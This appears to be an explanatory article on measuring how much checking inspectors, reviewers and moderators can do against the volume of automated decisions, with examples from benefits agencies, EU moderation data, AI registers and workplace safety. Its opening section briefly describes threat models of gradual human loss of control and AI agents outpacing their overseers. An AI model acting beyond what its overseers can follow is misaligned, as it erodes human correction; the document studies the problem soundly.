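# Measuring oversight capacity against the volume of AI-driven decisions

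## What oversight bandwidth means and how it is measured

Oversight bandwidth, or oversight capacity, is the amount of checking that a society or an organisation can do in a given period. Inspectors, auditors, judges, caseworkers and content moderators do most of this checking, and their working hours limit it. A decision about a person, an organisation or a piece of content is automated if software makes it, or if a person approves it without examining the case. The number of automated decisions has no comparable limit, because an office that runs such software can make a hundred times as many next year without hiring anyone.

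Oversight can fall short even when every owner supervises its own system. A bank may watch its lending model closely and a city its parking fines, and both may be satisfied with what they find, while nobody has the job or the hours to examine what all such systems decide together. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the largest version of this problem: humanity has no defined locus of authority, so it can lose control gradually as local delegations accumulate, even though many of them are rational for whoever makes them. The idea comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), which argued that people could permanently lose their influence without any sudden jump in AI capabilities. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) uses economics to identify a similar shortage, and calls human verification bandwidth the binding constraint on growth.

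Claims about humanity as a whole are hard to test, but a single agency or regulator can count its staff, its cases and its minutes of staff time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little instruction) working faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow. The paper warns that this can go unnoticed long before anything visibly fails, which is a reason to start counting early.

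Three measures are in common use. The staffing ratio is the number of inspectors, auditors or reviewers divided by the number of organisations, people or decisions they are responsible for. The audit coverage rate is the share of decisions, returns or organisations that someone examines in a given period. Review time per case is the working time a reviewer spends on one decision, return or organisation.

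### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) provides the vocabulary for comparing oversight with the need for it. It defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it, for instance by reviewing its outputs for errors. Oversight demand is how much oversight the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide that oversight, which takes expertise, labour and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is the oversight people actually carry out. The oversight gap is oversight demand minus oversight achieved.

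The subtraction uses achievement rather than capacity because an organisation may have enough reviewers and still skip reviews, out of thrift or negligence. It may also record reviews that involved little scrutiny. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, point out that when a software engineer approves a change, the log entry is the same whether the engineer read the code or only saw that the automated tests had passed.

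Chan and colleagues wrote only about AI research and development, but their definitions also apply fairly well to benefits offices, tax authorities and content platforms. Demand for oversight in these settings depends on how many decisions are made, how often they are wrong and how much harm a wrong one does. Automation can raise demand by increasing the number of decisions, and lower it if the software errs less often than clerks. Software can also add to capacity, because its detailed logs make its work easier to audit. The gap between demand and capacity therefore need not widen when an office automates.

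Chan and colleagues do not put a figure on the absolute level of demand for oversight, because people disagree about how much cost and delay oversight is worth. They look at changes in demand instead. The same difficulty applies to the oversight gap, which can be expressed in hours only after someone sets a standard, such as a 45-minute review for every refused claim.

### How staff, coverage and review time are linked

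An hour that a reviewer spends on one case is lost to every other case. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats the supervision of many AI agents as this kind of problem, in which the supervisor has to decide which agents deserve scrutiny. The constraint is older than AI and easy to write down. Suppose an office has $R$ reviewers, each with $H$ hours a year for reviewing. It takes $N$ decisions a year, and one review takes $t$ hours. If the reviewers examine a share $c$ of the decisions, they use $c \times N \times t$ hours, and they have $R \times H$ to use. Setting the two equal gives the coverage rate:

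$$c = \frac{R \times H}{N \times t}$$

The same equation, written as $c = (R/N) \times (H/t)$, relates the three measures. Coverage is the staffing ratio, $R/N$, multiplied by the number of reviews one person can complete in a year, $H/t$. An office can therefore report steady coverage while its staffing ratio falls sharply, if the time per review also falls sharply.

The equation is exact only if reviewers use all their hours and look at each case once; otherwise it gives an upper limit. It also uses a single value of $t$ for every case. Real caseloads mix quick cases with slow ones, so the hours spent on each type must add up to the total, and spending longer on each disability claim leaves less time for housing claims.

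Courts have planned their staffing this way for decades, using a method called weighted caseload. The Judicial Council of California's *Research and data* calls it "widely recognized and accepted". The National Center for State Courts' *Michigan Trial Courts Judicial Weighted Caseload Study* (2025) solves the equation for $R$ by multiplying the yearly filings of each case type by its case weight (the minutes a judge needs for a case of that type), adding up the results and dividing by the minutes a judge has in a year. The case weight is 1 minute for a civil traffic infraction and 930 minutes for a capital felony. In the study's worked example, a district court with 439,266 minutes of work a year needs 5.7 judges, before an allowance for administrative duties.

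The Michigan study first measured $t$ by having judges log their time for a month. In an overloaded court, judges spend less time on each case than they should, so a planner who put the logged times into the formula would wrongly conclude that the court had enough judges. The National Center for State Courts therefore asked judges whether they had enough time, and had panels of experienced judges revise some of the weights. The panel for adoption cases, for example, raised the weight from 50 minutes to 64 so that judges could read the files more thoroughly.

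### A benefits agency as an example

Consider an invented agency that decides claims for welfare benefits. It takes 100,000 decisions a year and employs 50 reviewers, each with 1,500 hours a year for checking. That makes 75,000 hours. At 45 minutes a case, the reviewers can examine every decision. (The figure of 1,500 hours is slightly generous. Michigan counts 1,284 hours a year for a judge in a single-county court, after holidays, training and administration, and at that rate the agency's reviewers would cover 86% of decisions.)

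The agency then automates, and the number of decisions rises to 10 million a year. If it still requires a 45-minute review of each one, oversight demand goes from 75,000 hours to 7.5 million, while capacity stays the same. The agency can review a smaller share of decisions, spend less time on each review, or hire more reviewers.

| | Decisions a year | Reviewers | Time per case | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
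| Before automation | 100,000 | 50 | 45 minutes | 100% |
| Keep the review time | 10 million | 50 | 45 minutes | 1% |
| Keep the coverage | 10 million | 50 | 27 seconds | 100% |
| Keep both | 10 million | 5,000 | 45 minutes | 100% |

These options can be combined, for example by reviewing 10% of cases for four and a half minutes each, but a staff of 50 still has only 75,000 hours. At 27 seconds per case, it is doubtful that anyone is reviewing the claims. By the definition above, a person who approves a claim without examining it has let the software decide.

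*Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (Meers, Durvasula and colleagues, Commonwealth Ombudsman's office, July 2017) describes how Centrelink, Australia's benefits agency, compared the income people had declared with tax records. Staff could investigate only about 20,000 mismatches a year by hand. A new online system, launched in July 2016, sent out about 20,000 letters a week. The department expected some 783,000 assessments in the system's first financial year, about 39 times what staff could do by hand.

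The department did this by removing the hours that compliance officers spent on each case. Under the old procedure, an officer asked the person for payslips, wrote to the employer if those did not come, and averaged a year's income across the fortnights only as a last resort. The new system used the averaged figure whenever the person did not supply the details in time. A technical review for the commission that later examined the scheme, known as robodebt, found no AI in it, only "relatively basic" automation, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023).

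### What the checking is for

Whether 1% coverage is far too little or more than enough depends on why the agency checks decisions. It might want to know how often its decisions are wrong, to correct individual decisions, or to make people more careful and honest because they expect a check.

A representative sample is enough to estimate an error rate. The United States uses one to measure payment errors in SNAP, its food-assistance programme. According to the US Department of Agriculture's page *SNAP Quality Control*, the states review about 50,000 household cases a year, interviewing the households and verifying the facts through several sources, and federal staff then re-review about half of them. The department uses both sets of results to calculate an error rate for each state and for the country. The national rate for fiscal year 2025 was 10.62%, or 10.1 billion dollars in over- and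 underpayments, according to *USDA Announces FY 2025 State Payment Error Rates in SNAP*, an announcement carried by Oklahoma Farm Report. If the invented agency reviewed 1% of its 10 million decisions, it would examine 100,000 cases, twice as many as the states review for SNAP and enough to estimate its error rate very precisely.

It would also leave nearly all of its mistakes in place. Reviewers can correct only the cases they open, so an agency that cares about individual claimants needs high coverage, at least of the decisions where errors do the most harm. US law, for example, requires the Social Security Administration to review at least half of the disability insurance claims that state offices allow, and the agency does so before the decisions take effect, according to its report for fiscal year 2024. Because the rule applies to allowed claims, it protects the fund against wrong awards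 but does not help claimants whom state offices wrongly turn down.

Deterrence works through people's expectations. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, ran a randomised experiment on more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. The government raised the chance of an audit from 4% to 100% for some projects, and those villages knew this in advance. Olken measured missing spending as the gap between each road's official cost and independent engineers' estimate of what it should have cost. Missing spending was 19.2% in the villages facing a certain audit and 27.7% elsewhere, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by the development economics research network J-PAL. Because the villages were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that audits change conduct. Even when an audit was certain, however, more than two-thirds of the loss remained.

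Checks deter only people who mind being caught. An upcoming audit does not change how eligibility software works, but it may make the claimants who fill in the forms and the managers who answer for the results more careful. One programme of checks can serve several purposes. SNAP reviewers draw their sample to estimate an error rate, but states must also correct the errors found in it, and a state with a persistently high rate can owe the federal government money.

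### Hours spent and errors found

Staff numbers, hours and even coverage are inputs that measure effort. The result that matters to a claimant is whether anyone caught the mistake, which also depends on the detection rate, $d$, the share of errors in the reviewed cases that the reviewer finds.

The detection rate, or the share of errors that reviewers catch, is seldom 100%, even for trained people doing careful work. In *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, Judi See had 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons complex examine 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, compared with an industry average that See puts at 80%, but they also rejected 35% of the good ones. A high detection rate can therefore come partly from a readiness to reject, which in a benefits office would mean overturning correct decisions.

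Benefit claims are not machined parts, but 80% is a reasonable figure to lend the invented agency. Suppose also that 5% of its decisions are wrong, both before and after automation. If reviewers pick cases at random, the errors that remain after checking are

$$N \times e \times (1 - c \times d)$$

where $e$ is the error rate. Before automation there are 5,000 errors a year; the reviewers find 4,000, and 1,000 remain. Afterwards there are 500,000. The reviewers examine 1% of cases, which contain 5,000 errors, and again find 4,000. An annual report that listed staff, hours worked and errors corrected would look the same in both years, while remaining errors had risen from 1,000 to 496,000. Hiring up to 5,000 reviewers would restore full coverage and still leave 100,000 errors, because the same 20% slips past on a hundred times the volume.

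If reviewers instead spent 27 seconds on every case, they would need to catch only 0.8% of the errors to match the 4,000 that the thorough reviews find. But they would also review 9.5 million correct decisions, and if they wrongly reversed 1% of those, they would create 95,000 new errors. The agency cannot tell which option is better without knowing how detection and false alarms change with review time.

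Measuring how many errors reviewers catch takes a second, better check. The experimenters in See's study knew which parts were defective, so See could calculate a detection rate. An office can plant known errors among its cases, or have a second team repeat some of the reviews, as federal staff do for SNAP. Chan and colleagues similarly propose that AI companies take a random sample of AI-generated work, record what kind of human review each item received, and track how many defects are found and when. They consider this the most direct measure of the oversight gap, but also one of the more laborious, partly because people disagree about what counts as a defect.

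That disagreement can make a review fail however many hours go into it. Meers and colleagues report that when the Ombudsman's office examined the Centrelink system in 2017, it was satisfied that the debts were accurate based on the information the department held, and it concentrated on whether the system was usable, transparent and fair. The scheme ran until 2019 and, according to InDaily, unlawfully recovered more than 750 million Australian dollars from 380,000 people.

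## Counting automated decisions

The staffing ratio and the coverage rate both divide by the number of decisions, $N$. An agency that sends a letter about every claim can find $N$ by counting its letters. Anyone who wants a total for a whole industry or government must first define what counts as one decision, and few organisations publish any figure.

### Decisions, people, systems or organisations

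Suppose the hypothetical benefits agency used to decide one claim a year for each of 100,000 people, and its software now assesses 1 million people ten times a year. The amount to oversee has grown a hundredfold if measured in decisions, tenfold if measured in people, and hardly at all by some other units.

| Unit | Before automation | After automation | Units per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 100,000 | 10 million | from 2,000 to 200,000 |
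| People affected | 100,000 | 1 million | from 2,000 to 20,000 |
| Automated systems | 0 | 1 | one system for all 50 |
| Organisations | 1 | 1 | no change |

Each unit suits a different kind of checker. Reviewers open cases, so their workload depends on the number of decisions. An ombudsman hears from people, and a claimant with ten wrong assessments will probably complain once. Engineers test systems, and inspectorates visit organisations. A trend in one unit is poor evidence about another, since the number of decisions to check can grow while the number of regulated agencies stays the same.

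The number of automated decisions depends on what an agency counts as one decision. To settle one claim, software may verify an identity, estimate an income and set a payment, and the agency can log that as one decision or three. An AI agent working on the same claim might take hundreds of actions. Counts are comparable from year to year only if the logging rule stays the same.

### Weighting by stakes and reversibility

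A plain count treats a routine renewal and the loss of someone's only income as equal. The agency could correct for this with case weights like the courts', but based on stakes instead of minutes. If it takes $N_i$ decisions of each type and gives that type a weight of $w_i$, the weighted count is

$$N_w = \sum_i w_i N_i$$

Suppose an agency makes 10 million automated decisions, of which 9.5 million confirm an existing payment, 450,000 adjust one slightly and 50,000 end one. The agency gives a weight of 1 to ending a payment, 0.05 to an adjustment and 0.001 to a confirmation, so the weighted total is 50,000 + 22,500 + 9,500, or 82,000. If the 100,000 decisions it made before automation were all full rulings on new claims, each with a weight of 1, then oversight demand has fallen by 18% even though the number of decisions has risen a hundredfold.

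That result depends heavily on the weight given to a confirmation. If the weight is 0.01 instead of 0.001, the total becomes 167,500, which would mean demand has grown by two-thirds. The weight is a judgement about how much a wrong confirmation matters, and two reasonable officials could easily differ by a factor of ten.

The weights should also account for how reversible a mistake is. An underpayment that the agency notices within a week and repays does less damage than one of the same size that leads to an eviction. A workable weight would therefore reflect how much harm a mistake does, how long it usually goes uncorrected, and how much of the harm a later correction can undo.

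### One judgement, repeated

Decisions made by the same model are also not independent of one another. If clerks make the agency's 10 million yearly decisions and each decision has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the number of errors will almost always fall within about 1,400 of 500,000. Suppose instead that a single program handles every claim, and that 5% of claims involve irregular income. The program will make no errors of this kind if it applies the rule for irregular income correctly, but will repeat the same error 500,000 times if it doesn't.

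Centrelink's income averaging was a single mistaken judgement that its software applied to hundreds of thousands of people. When decisions share an error like this, the number of rules and model versions in use is a better guide than the number of decisions to how many separate things can go wrong. Shared errors change what a sample can reveal. They are also easier to correct, because once somebody finds the faulty rule, the agency can fix it and rerun every affected case, whereas it would have to find individual clerks' mistakes one by one.

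### The EU's log of moderation decisions

Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), an online platform must send a user a "statement of reasons" each time it removes or restricts something the user has posted, and must file a copy without personal data in a public database, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In the 180 days to about the start of September 2026, 367 platforms filed 3,804,771,378 statements, or about 21 million a day, according to the Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*. The platforms marked 43% of the decisions as fully automated.

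The total varies a good deal. The European Commission's *Search "Statements of reasons"* page showed 2.24 billion statements for the six months to mid-June 2026. That was a 70% rise in under three months, although the two windows overlap by about half. Such a fast change probably comes more from a few large filers than from moderation in general. Maynard, in *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, found from the Commission's monthly aggregates that Google Shopping alone files the large majority of statements, nearly all of them about product listings.

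On social media, by contrast, the daily number of statements fell slightly. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) counted 439 million statements from eight large social media platforms between late September 2023 and late January 2024, or about 3.6 million a day. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) counted 630 million from the same eight in the second half of 2025, or about 3.4 million a day. The database's overall total is therefore not evidence that social media companies were moderating far more.

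Papaevangelou and Votta also found that platforms applied 99% of these decisions uniformly across the European Economic Area. This is consistent with platforms repeatedly applying company-wide rules, though it does not prove that there were few underlying judgements.

The database could support a count weighted by the severity and duration of restrictions. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lists restrictions that range from labelling a post to terminating an account, and platforms can give an end date or leave it blank if the restriction is indefinite. The database cannot support a count of people affected, because the statements carry no personal data. The nearest substitute is the number of statements per user. Based on totals compiled by Trujillo and colleagues, Pinterest filed two statements per monthly user in the second half of 2025, Facebook 0.7 and X 0.003. But user numbers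 can be unreliable. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

Decisions to leave something up are missing altogether, because platforms file a statement only when they restrict something. This omission is large, since a filter that scans every upload makes a decision about each one, and nearly all of those decisions leave no entry. The missing decisions include those where the filter fails to catch a rule-breaking item. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of user content was 98.9% accurate but had a recall of 0.15%, recall being the share of rule-breaking items that the system catches. Both figures can be true, because a system that flags almost nothing is right nearly all the time if very few uploads break the rules.

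### How many decisions involved a person

If 43% of the decisions were fully automated, people would have been involved in the other 57%, or about 12 million a day. Suppose a person spent 27 seconds on each one, the time the invented agency's reviewers have if they try to cover everything. The reviews would take about 90,000 hours a day. With six hours of reviewing in a shift, that would require 15,000 people on duty every day of the week, not counting the staff needed to consider appeals and posts that stay up.

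The DSA requires the largest platforms to report on their moderation teams, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators for the second half of 2025. It filed about 52 million statements in that period, or 47 a day per moderator. A person could spend several minutes on each of 47 items in a shift, so YouTube's staffing does not rule out human review of every decision it logged.

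It does not establish this either, because YouTube gave no context for the 6,024, and the moderators may spend much of their time on other work. Trujillo and colleagues describe similar problems elsewhere. Platforms report moderators by language, so a person who speaks three languages can appear three times. X listed more moderators proficient in English than it had moderators. Facebook and Instagram share a pool of moderators, some of whom also handle content from outside the EU. The number of reviewers, $R$, is therefore as hard to determine as $N$.

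The labels are a bigger weakness. Platforms must describe each decision as fully automated, partially automated or not automated, but the Commission's schema offers the three options without defining them. (EU law draws its own lines in other places. *When is a decision automated?* explains that the EU's data protection law bases protection on whether a decision is "solely automated", and the AI Act on whether a system is "high-risk".) Each company has been left to its own reading, and Trujillo and colleagues found that the readings diverge widely:

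- TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated.
- Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, marked none that way, although Meta's own reports describe extensive automated moderation. The two filed 237 million statements, 38% of the total for the eight platforms.
- Pinterest marked 99% as partially automated, while reporting elsewhere that it relies very heavily on automation alone.
- X marked practically all its decisions as not automated, yet dated them to the day the content appeared, which the researchers call implausible.

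If "partially automated" decisions are counted as "fully automated", the share of automated decisions in Facebook's statements comes close to the share in its report. Much of what Facebook logs as partially automated is therefore probably what it elsewhere calls automated. A person may have had some part in these decisions, for instance by judging one image whose copies the software then removed. But if nobody examined the copies, removing them was still an automated decision.

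Most of these discrepancies point to more automation on social media than the labels indicate. For those platforms, the 43% is therefore better read as a low estimate, and the 12 million a day as an upper limit on human involvement. No comparable check exists for the shopping sites that supply most of the statements.

The platforms' two sets of figures give different totals for the number of decisions. The table, drawn from the comparison by Trujillo and colleagues, shows how many actions each platform took on its own initiative to enforce its terms in the second half of 2025.

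| Platform | In the database (millions) | In its own report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | none | 20.87 |

The reports total 794 million actions, 27% more than the database's 625 million. The database is missing almost all activity for X and for YouTube's user content. X took a median of 31 days to file a statement and TikTok nearly 18, so decisions can be counted in a later period than the one in which they took effect.

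### What appeals reveal about errors

Users can appeal a restriction to the platform, and then to an independent dispute body. From when the law began to apply until February 2026, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions to platforms, which reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the first half of 2025, dispute bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The counts of appeals, disputes and the 3.8 billion statements all cover different periods, so dividing one by another would give a meaningless rate.

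It would be a mistake to conclude that platforms get 30% of their decisions wrong. People choose whether to appeal, and those with a good case have more reason to. With $e$ again as the error rate, let $a_w$ be the share of wrong decisions that people appeal and $a_r$ the share of right ones. If the appeal body always rules correctly, the reversal rate is

$$\frac{e \times a_w}{e \times a_w + (1 - e) \times a_r}$$

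The invented agency gets 5% of its 10 million decisions wrong. If 20% of the wrongly treated claimants and 2% of the others appeal, it receives 290,000 appeals and reverses 34% of them. If only 5% of the wrongly treated claimants appeal because they are less aware of their rights, it reverses 12%, even though the error rate is still 5%. A falling reversal rate could therefore mean that decisions have improved or that more wrongly treated claimants are discouraged from appealing.

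Appeal bodies also make mistakes, and a platform may restore a post for reasons other than having been wrong. The number of reversals is still informative, though the rate is not. Platforms reversed their decisions on review almost 50 million times, which is a rough minimum for their mistakes because many people never appeal.

The overturn rate at outside bodies also depends on the denominator. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, reports in its *Transparency Report* that it received over 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026. About 12,400 fell within its remit, and it made about 10,300 decisions. In 72% of these, the platform had not supplied the content, so the centre found for the user by default. When the centre could see the content, it overturned the platform's decision 59% of the time. Users won 88% of all decisions, but most of those wins were defaults, which do not show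 whether the platform had been right.

Account suspensions received little scrutiny despite their high stakes. People who had lost an account brought 44% of the eligible disputes, and Appeals Centre Europe notes that a banned user can lose contacts or income. But platforms supplied the relevant content so rarely that the centre could examine fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 suspensions within its remit. It overturned about a third of those it examined.

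The centre also hears complaints about platforms' refusals to take down posts, which the EU database does not record. It examined more than 2,100 of these complaints and disagreed with the platform in 63% of them. That rate is subject to the same self-selection, but it shows that errors occur among the decisions missing from the database.

### Government registers of algorithms

Governments have taken another approach by listing the systems they use. Every year the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has federal agencies compile an inventory of AI "use cases". OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency designs, buys or uses AI to advance its work. Agencies state what problem the AI is meant to solve, who built it, whether it handles personal information and, for the riskiest uses, whether people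 can appeal. The inventory has no field for how many decisions a system makes or how many people it affects.

The latest inventory, for 2025, contains 3,611 use cases. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) put the increase at 105%, from 1,757 the year before. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) put it at 69%. The two agree on the 2025 total but use different baselines for 2024. The Brookings percentages imply about 2,130 use cases that year.

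Some of the growth does not reflect greater use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but the agency told FedScoop, for *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, that the jump came from changes in reporting, mainly the inclusion of research projects. Without NASA, the increase on the Brookings baseline would be about 51%. Not every listed use case is running, either. Agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), and FedScoop reports that agencies had already retired about 9%.

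Agencies' AI inventories omit a considerable amount. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to report. Other agencies can declare 20 common uses of commercial AI, such as drafting documents and sorting email, on a short collective list. That list can indicate size, but in users rather than decisions. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026), for example, gives "1-100" licences or users for each product.

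The inventory contains a crude weighting by stakes, the label "high-impact", which agencies gave to 445 use cases. Under the Biden administration, the equivalent labels covered AI that controlled or significantly influenced an outcome. The Trump administration narrowed this to AI that serves as the principal basis for an outcome. Brookings matched entries across the two years and found 32 that had lost their high-risk status, including tools that triage threats for the FBI. Under the newer definition, software that ranks cases could go unlabeled even if the official using it nearly always follows the ranking. More than 85% of the deployed high-impact entries lacked some of the required information about risk controls.

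Britain's register is smaller and narrower. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), and allows exemptions for sensitive information. A post on the official Data in government blog, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), counted 59 records in May 2025. The register had 125 by about April 2026, according to the OECD's *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, and Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic transparency corpus* later gathered 136 records from 73 public bodies.

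The number of British records more than doubled, but this is weak evidence of how fast automation is spreading. The government had promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for tools its departments had identified by March 2025, so much of the increase came from clearing a backlog. The Dutch government's algorithm register, which opened in December 2022, also has a separate entry for each algorithm.

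Registers like these show which systems exist and whom to ask about them, but they are little help in calculating oversight demand. The Social Security Administration listed 17 use cases that support service delivery and benefits processing, and that total counts a tool that touches a few hundred claims a year the same as one that touches every claim. The invented agency's software would likewise be one entry, whether it decided 100,000 claims or 10 million. If registers also listed the number of decisions a year, broken down by outcome, readers could compare that number with the number of reviewers at an agency and work out how much those reviewers can check.

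## Inspectors per regulated organisation

A regulator rarely knows how many decisions the firms it oversees make in a year, but it usually knows roughly how many firms there are, so it can calculate the number of inspectors per firm. A figure such as 0.00014 inspectors per workplace means little to most people, so campaigners often convert it into an inspection interval, the average time between visits to the same organisation.

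### How to calculate the interval

Suppose a regulator oversees $M$ organisations and has $R$ inspectors, each of whom makes $v$ inspections a year. The average interval in years is

$$T = \frac{M}{R \times v}$$

The inspection interval is the inverse of the coverage rate. A regulator that visits 2% of its organisations each year needs 50 years to visit them all. As with reviews of single cases, a regulator can halve the interval by halving the length of its inspections.

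The AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, calculates how long inspectors from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety law, would need to visit each workplace once. According to EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*, the federation's 2026 report counts 618 federal inspectors and 1,033 employed by states that run their own programmes. Together they cover 12 million workplaces and 155 million workers. The federal inspectors would need 191 years, compared with 84 years in 1991.

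State inspectors cover many of the 12 million workplaces, so dividing that number by 618 does not give the 191-year figure. The country as a whole has one inspector for about 7,270 workplaces. If the national interval were also 191 years, each inspector would make about 38 visits a year.

The number of visits each inspector makes per year varies enormously between countries. The International Labour Organization's dataset *Labour inspection visits per inspector* gives yearly figures of 13 to 27 for Cuba and 191 to 314 for Cyprus's Department of Labour Inspection. At the Cypriot average of 232, the same 1,651 American inspectors would take 31 years to visit every workplace. But a quick look at a shop and a week at an oil refinery each count as one visit, so a short interval between inspections may only mean that the visits are short.

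The American interval has grown mainly because there are more workplaces to inspect. Since 1991 the number of inspectors has fallen by 15%, from 1,953 to 1,651, while the number of workplaces has risen by 85%, from 6.5 million to about 12 million. If OSHA and the states had kept all 1,953 inspectors, the number of workplaces per inspector would still have risen from about 3,330 to 6,140.

The AFL-CIO wants more inspectors, and its report attacks the Trump administration for driving staff out, but its data come largely from government records. Earlier editions show that most of the increase in the inspection interval came before the recent cuts. The interval had reached 159 years by 2017, according to a chart from the House Education and the Workforce Committee Democrats' *Years to Inspect Workplaces within Federal OSHA’s Jurisdiction*, and 186 years by 2023, according to ASSP's *10 facts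 about the state of workplace safety in the US*.

Maine AFL-CIO's *55 years after OSHA opened its doors Trump administration attacks workers rights* gives 5.0 OSHA inspectors per million workers, the lowest in at least 45 years. The totals above give 10.7 per million for federal and state inspectors together, or 4.0 for federal inspectors alone, so the 5.0 must use a different count of inspectors or workers, which makes it hard to interpret.

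### Why an average interval misleads

Inspectors target particular workplaces rather than visiting all of them in rotation. One large federal programme, Site-Specific Targeting, sends them to the most hazardous workplaces outside construction, especially those with two to four times the average injury rate, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*.

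The average interval between inspections can hide large differences between workplaces when inspectors target the most dangerous ones. With 191,000 workplaces and 1,000 visits a year, the average interval is 191 years. If inspectors spend half their visits on the 2,000 most dangerous sites, the overall figure stays the same, but each of those sites gets a visit every four years and the other 189,000 wait 378 years on average.

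ASSP reports that federal OSHA inspected the workplace in response to 40% of formal complaints, so an employer whose staff have filed one faces a far higher chance of inspection than 1 in 191.

Inspection targeting is only as good as the data it uses. Employers reported nearly 3.1 million injuries and illnesses in 2024, while the AFL-CIO estimates the true number in private industry at 5.0 to 7.5 million a year. An employer that hides its injuries may also lower its chance of being inspected.

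The interval does not measure safety either. The AFL-CIO itself says that workplaces have become safer over the decades in which the interval more than doubled. This does not show that inspectors are useless, because technology and the mix of jobs also changed.

### Benchmarks and fixed schedules

The International Labour Organization has suggested a benchmark of one inspector for every 10,000 workers in industrialised market economies, one for every 20,000 in transition economies and one for every 40,000 in less developed countries, according to the European Trade Union Institute. The United States has one safety inspector for every 93,877 workers. It would need 15,500 inspectors to meet the benchmark for industrialised countries, and about 3,900 to meet even the one for less developed countries.

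This comparison makes American staffing look somewhat worse than it is. The benchmark covers all labour inspectors, who in many countries also enforce rules on pay and hours, whereas OSHA's inspectors deal only with safety and health. National counts can also differ in which inspectors they include. The ILO's *Inspectors per 10'000 employed persons* gives 2.3 for Aruba, about 1.1 for Armenia and between 0.18 and 0.41 for Argentina, but the Argentine figures come from a national plan for registering employment and may leave out other inspectors.

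Even if the United States met the benchmark, its 15,500 inspectors, making 38 visits each a year, would take about 20 years to reach every workplace. Two countries with the same ratio could also get different results. ILO's *Effective enforcement of labour standards* (2026) treats inspection as one part of a system that includes law-making, dispute settlement and cooperation with employers and unions.

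Some laws instead fix the interval between inspections, $T$, and leave the agency to find enough inspectors. The United States, for example, requires inspectors to visit each mine several times a year. The agency has not found enough inspectors to do this, according to the AFL-CIO report quoted in El Semanario (2026). The requirement still gives the public a definite standard for judging the agency's staffing.

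Nuclear power plants get even closer attention. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long posted resident inspectors who work at the plants all year, so the interval between visits is not a useful measure there. Even one resident inspector per plant would be about 7,000 times as many inspectors per site as workplace safety has. A government can afford that level of staffing for a few dozen sites where an accident could be catastrophic, but not for 12 million workplaces.

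### What an inspection achieves

The effect of inspections is difficult to learn from ordinary records because inspectors tend to go to more dangerous workplaces. A plain comparison would find more injuries at inspected firms and might suggest that inspections cause them. California chose some workplaces for inspection at random, which provides a way to avoid this problem. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared changes in injuries and business results over time at 409 of these workplaces and 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not chosen.

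Levine (2012) told a US House committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries than the control group and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival. Because inspections were assigned at random, this is good evidence that they prevent injuries at the firms inspected. The evidence that they do no economic harm is weaker, since a small loss of jobs could go undetected in a sample of 818 workplaces.

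A 9% reduction in injuries at inspected workplaces has little effect on the national total if visits are rare. If inspectors visited one workplace in 191 each year, chosen at random, and cut injuries there by 9%, the national total would fall by about 0.05% that year. Sending them to sites with two to four times the usual injury rate would raise that to between 0.1% and 0.2%, assuming the same percentage reduction. If the reduction at each site lasted several years, the benefit would build up but remain small. A thinly staffed inspectorate can therefore make a large difference only if it influences employers it does not visit.

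Publicity is one way to do this. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about violations that led to a fine of at least $40,000, and sent them to local media and trade publications (Safety+Health, *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, 2020). Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) used that threshold as a natural experiment. Facilities fined just above and just below $40,000 are probably much alike, but OSHA publicised only those above it, so differences in how other employers behaved afterwards can show the effect of the press release.

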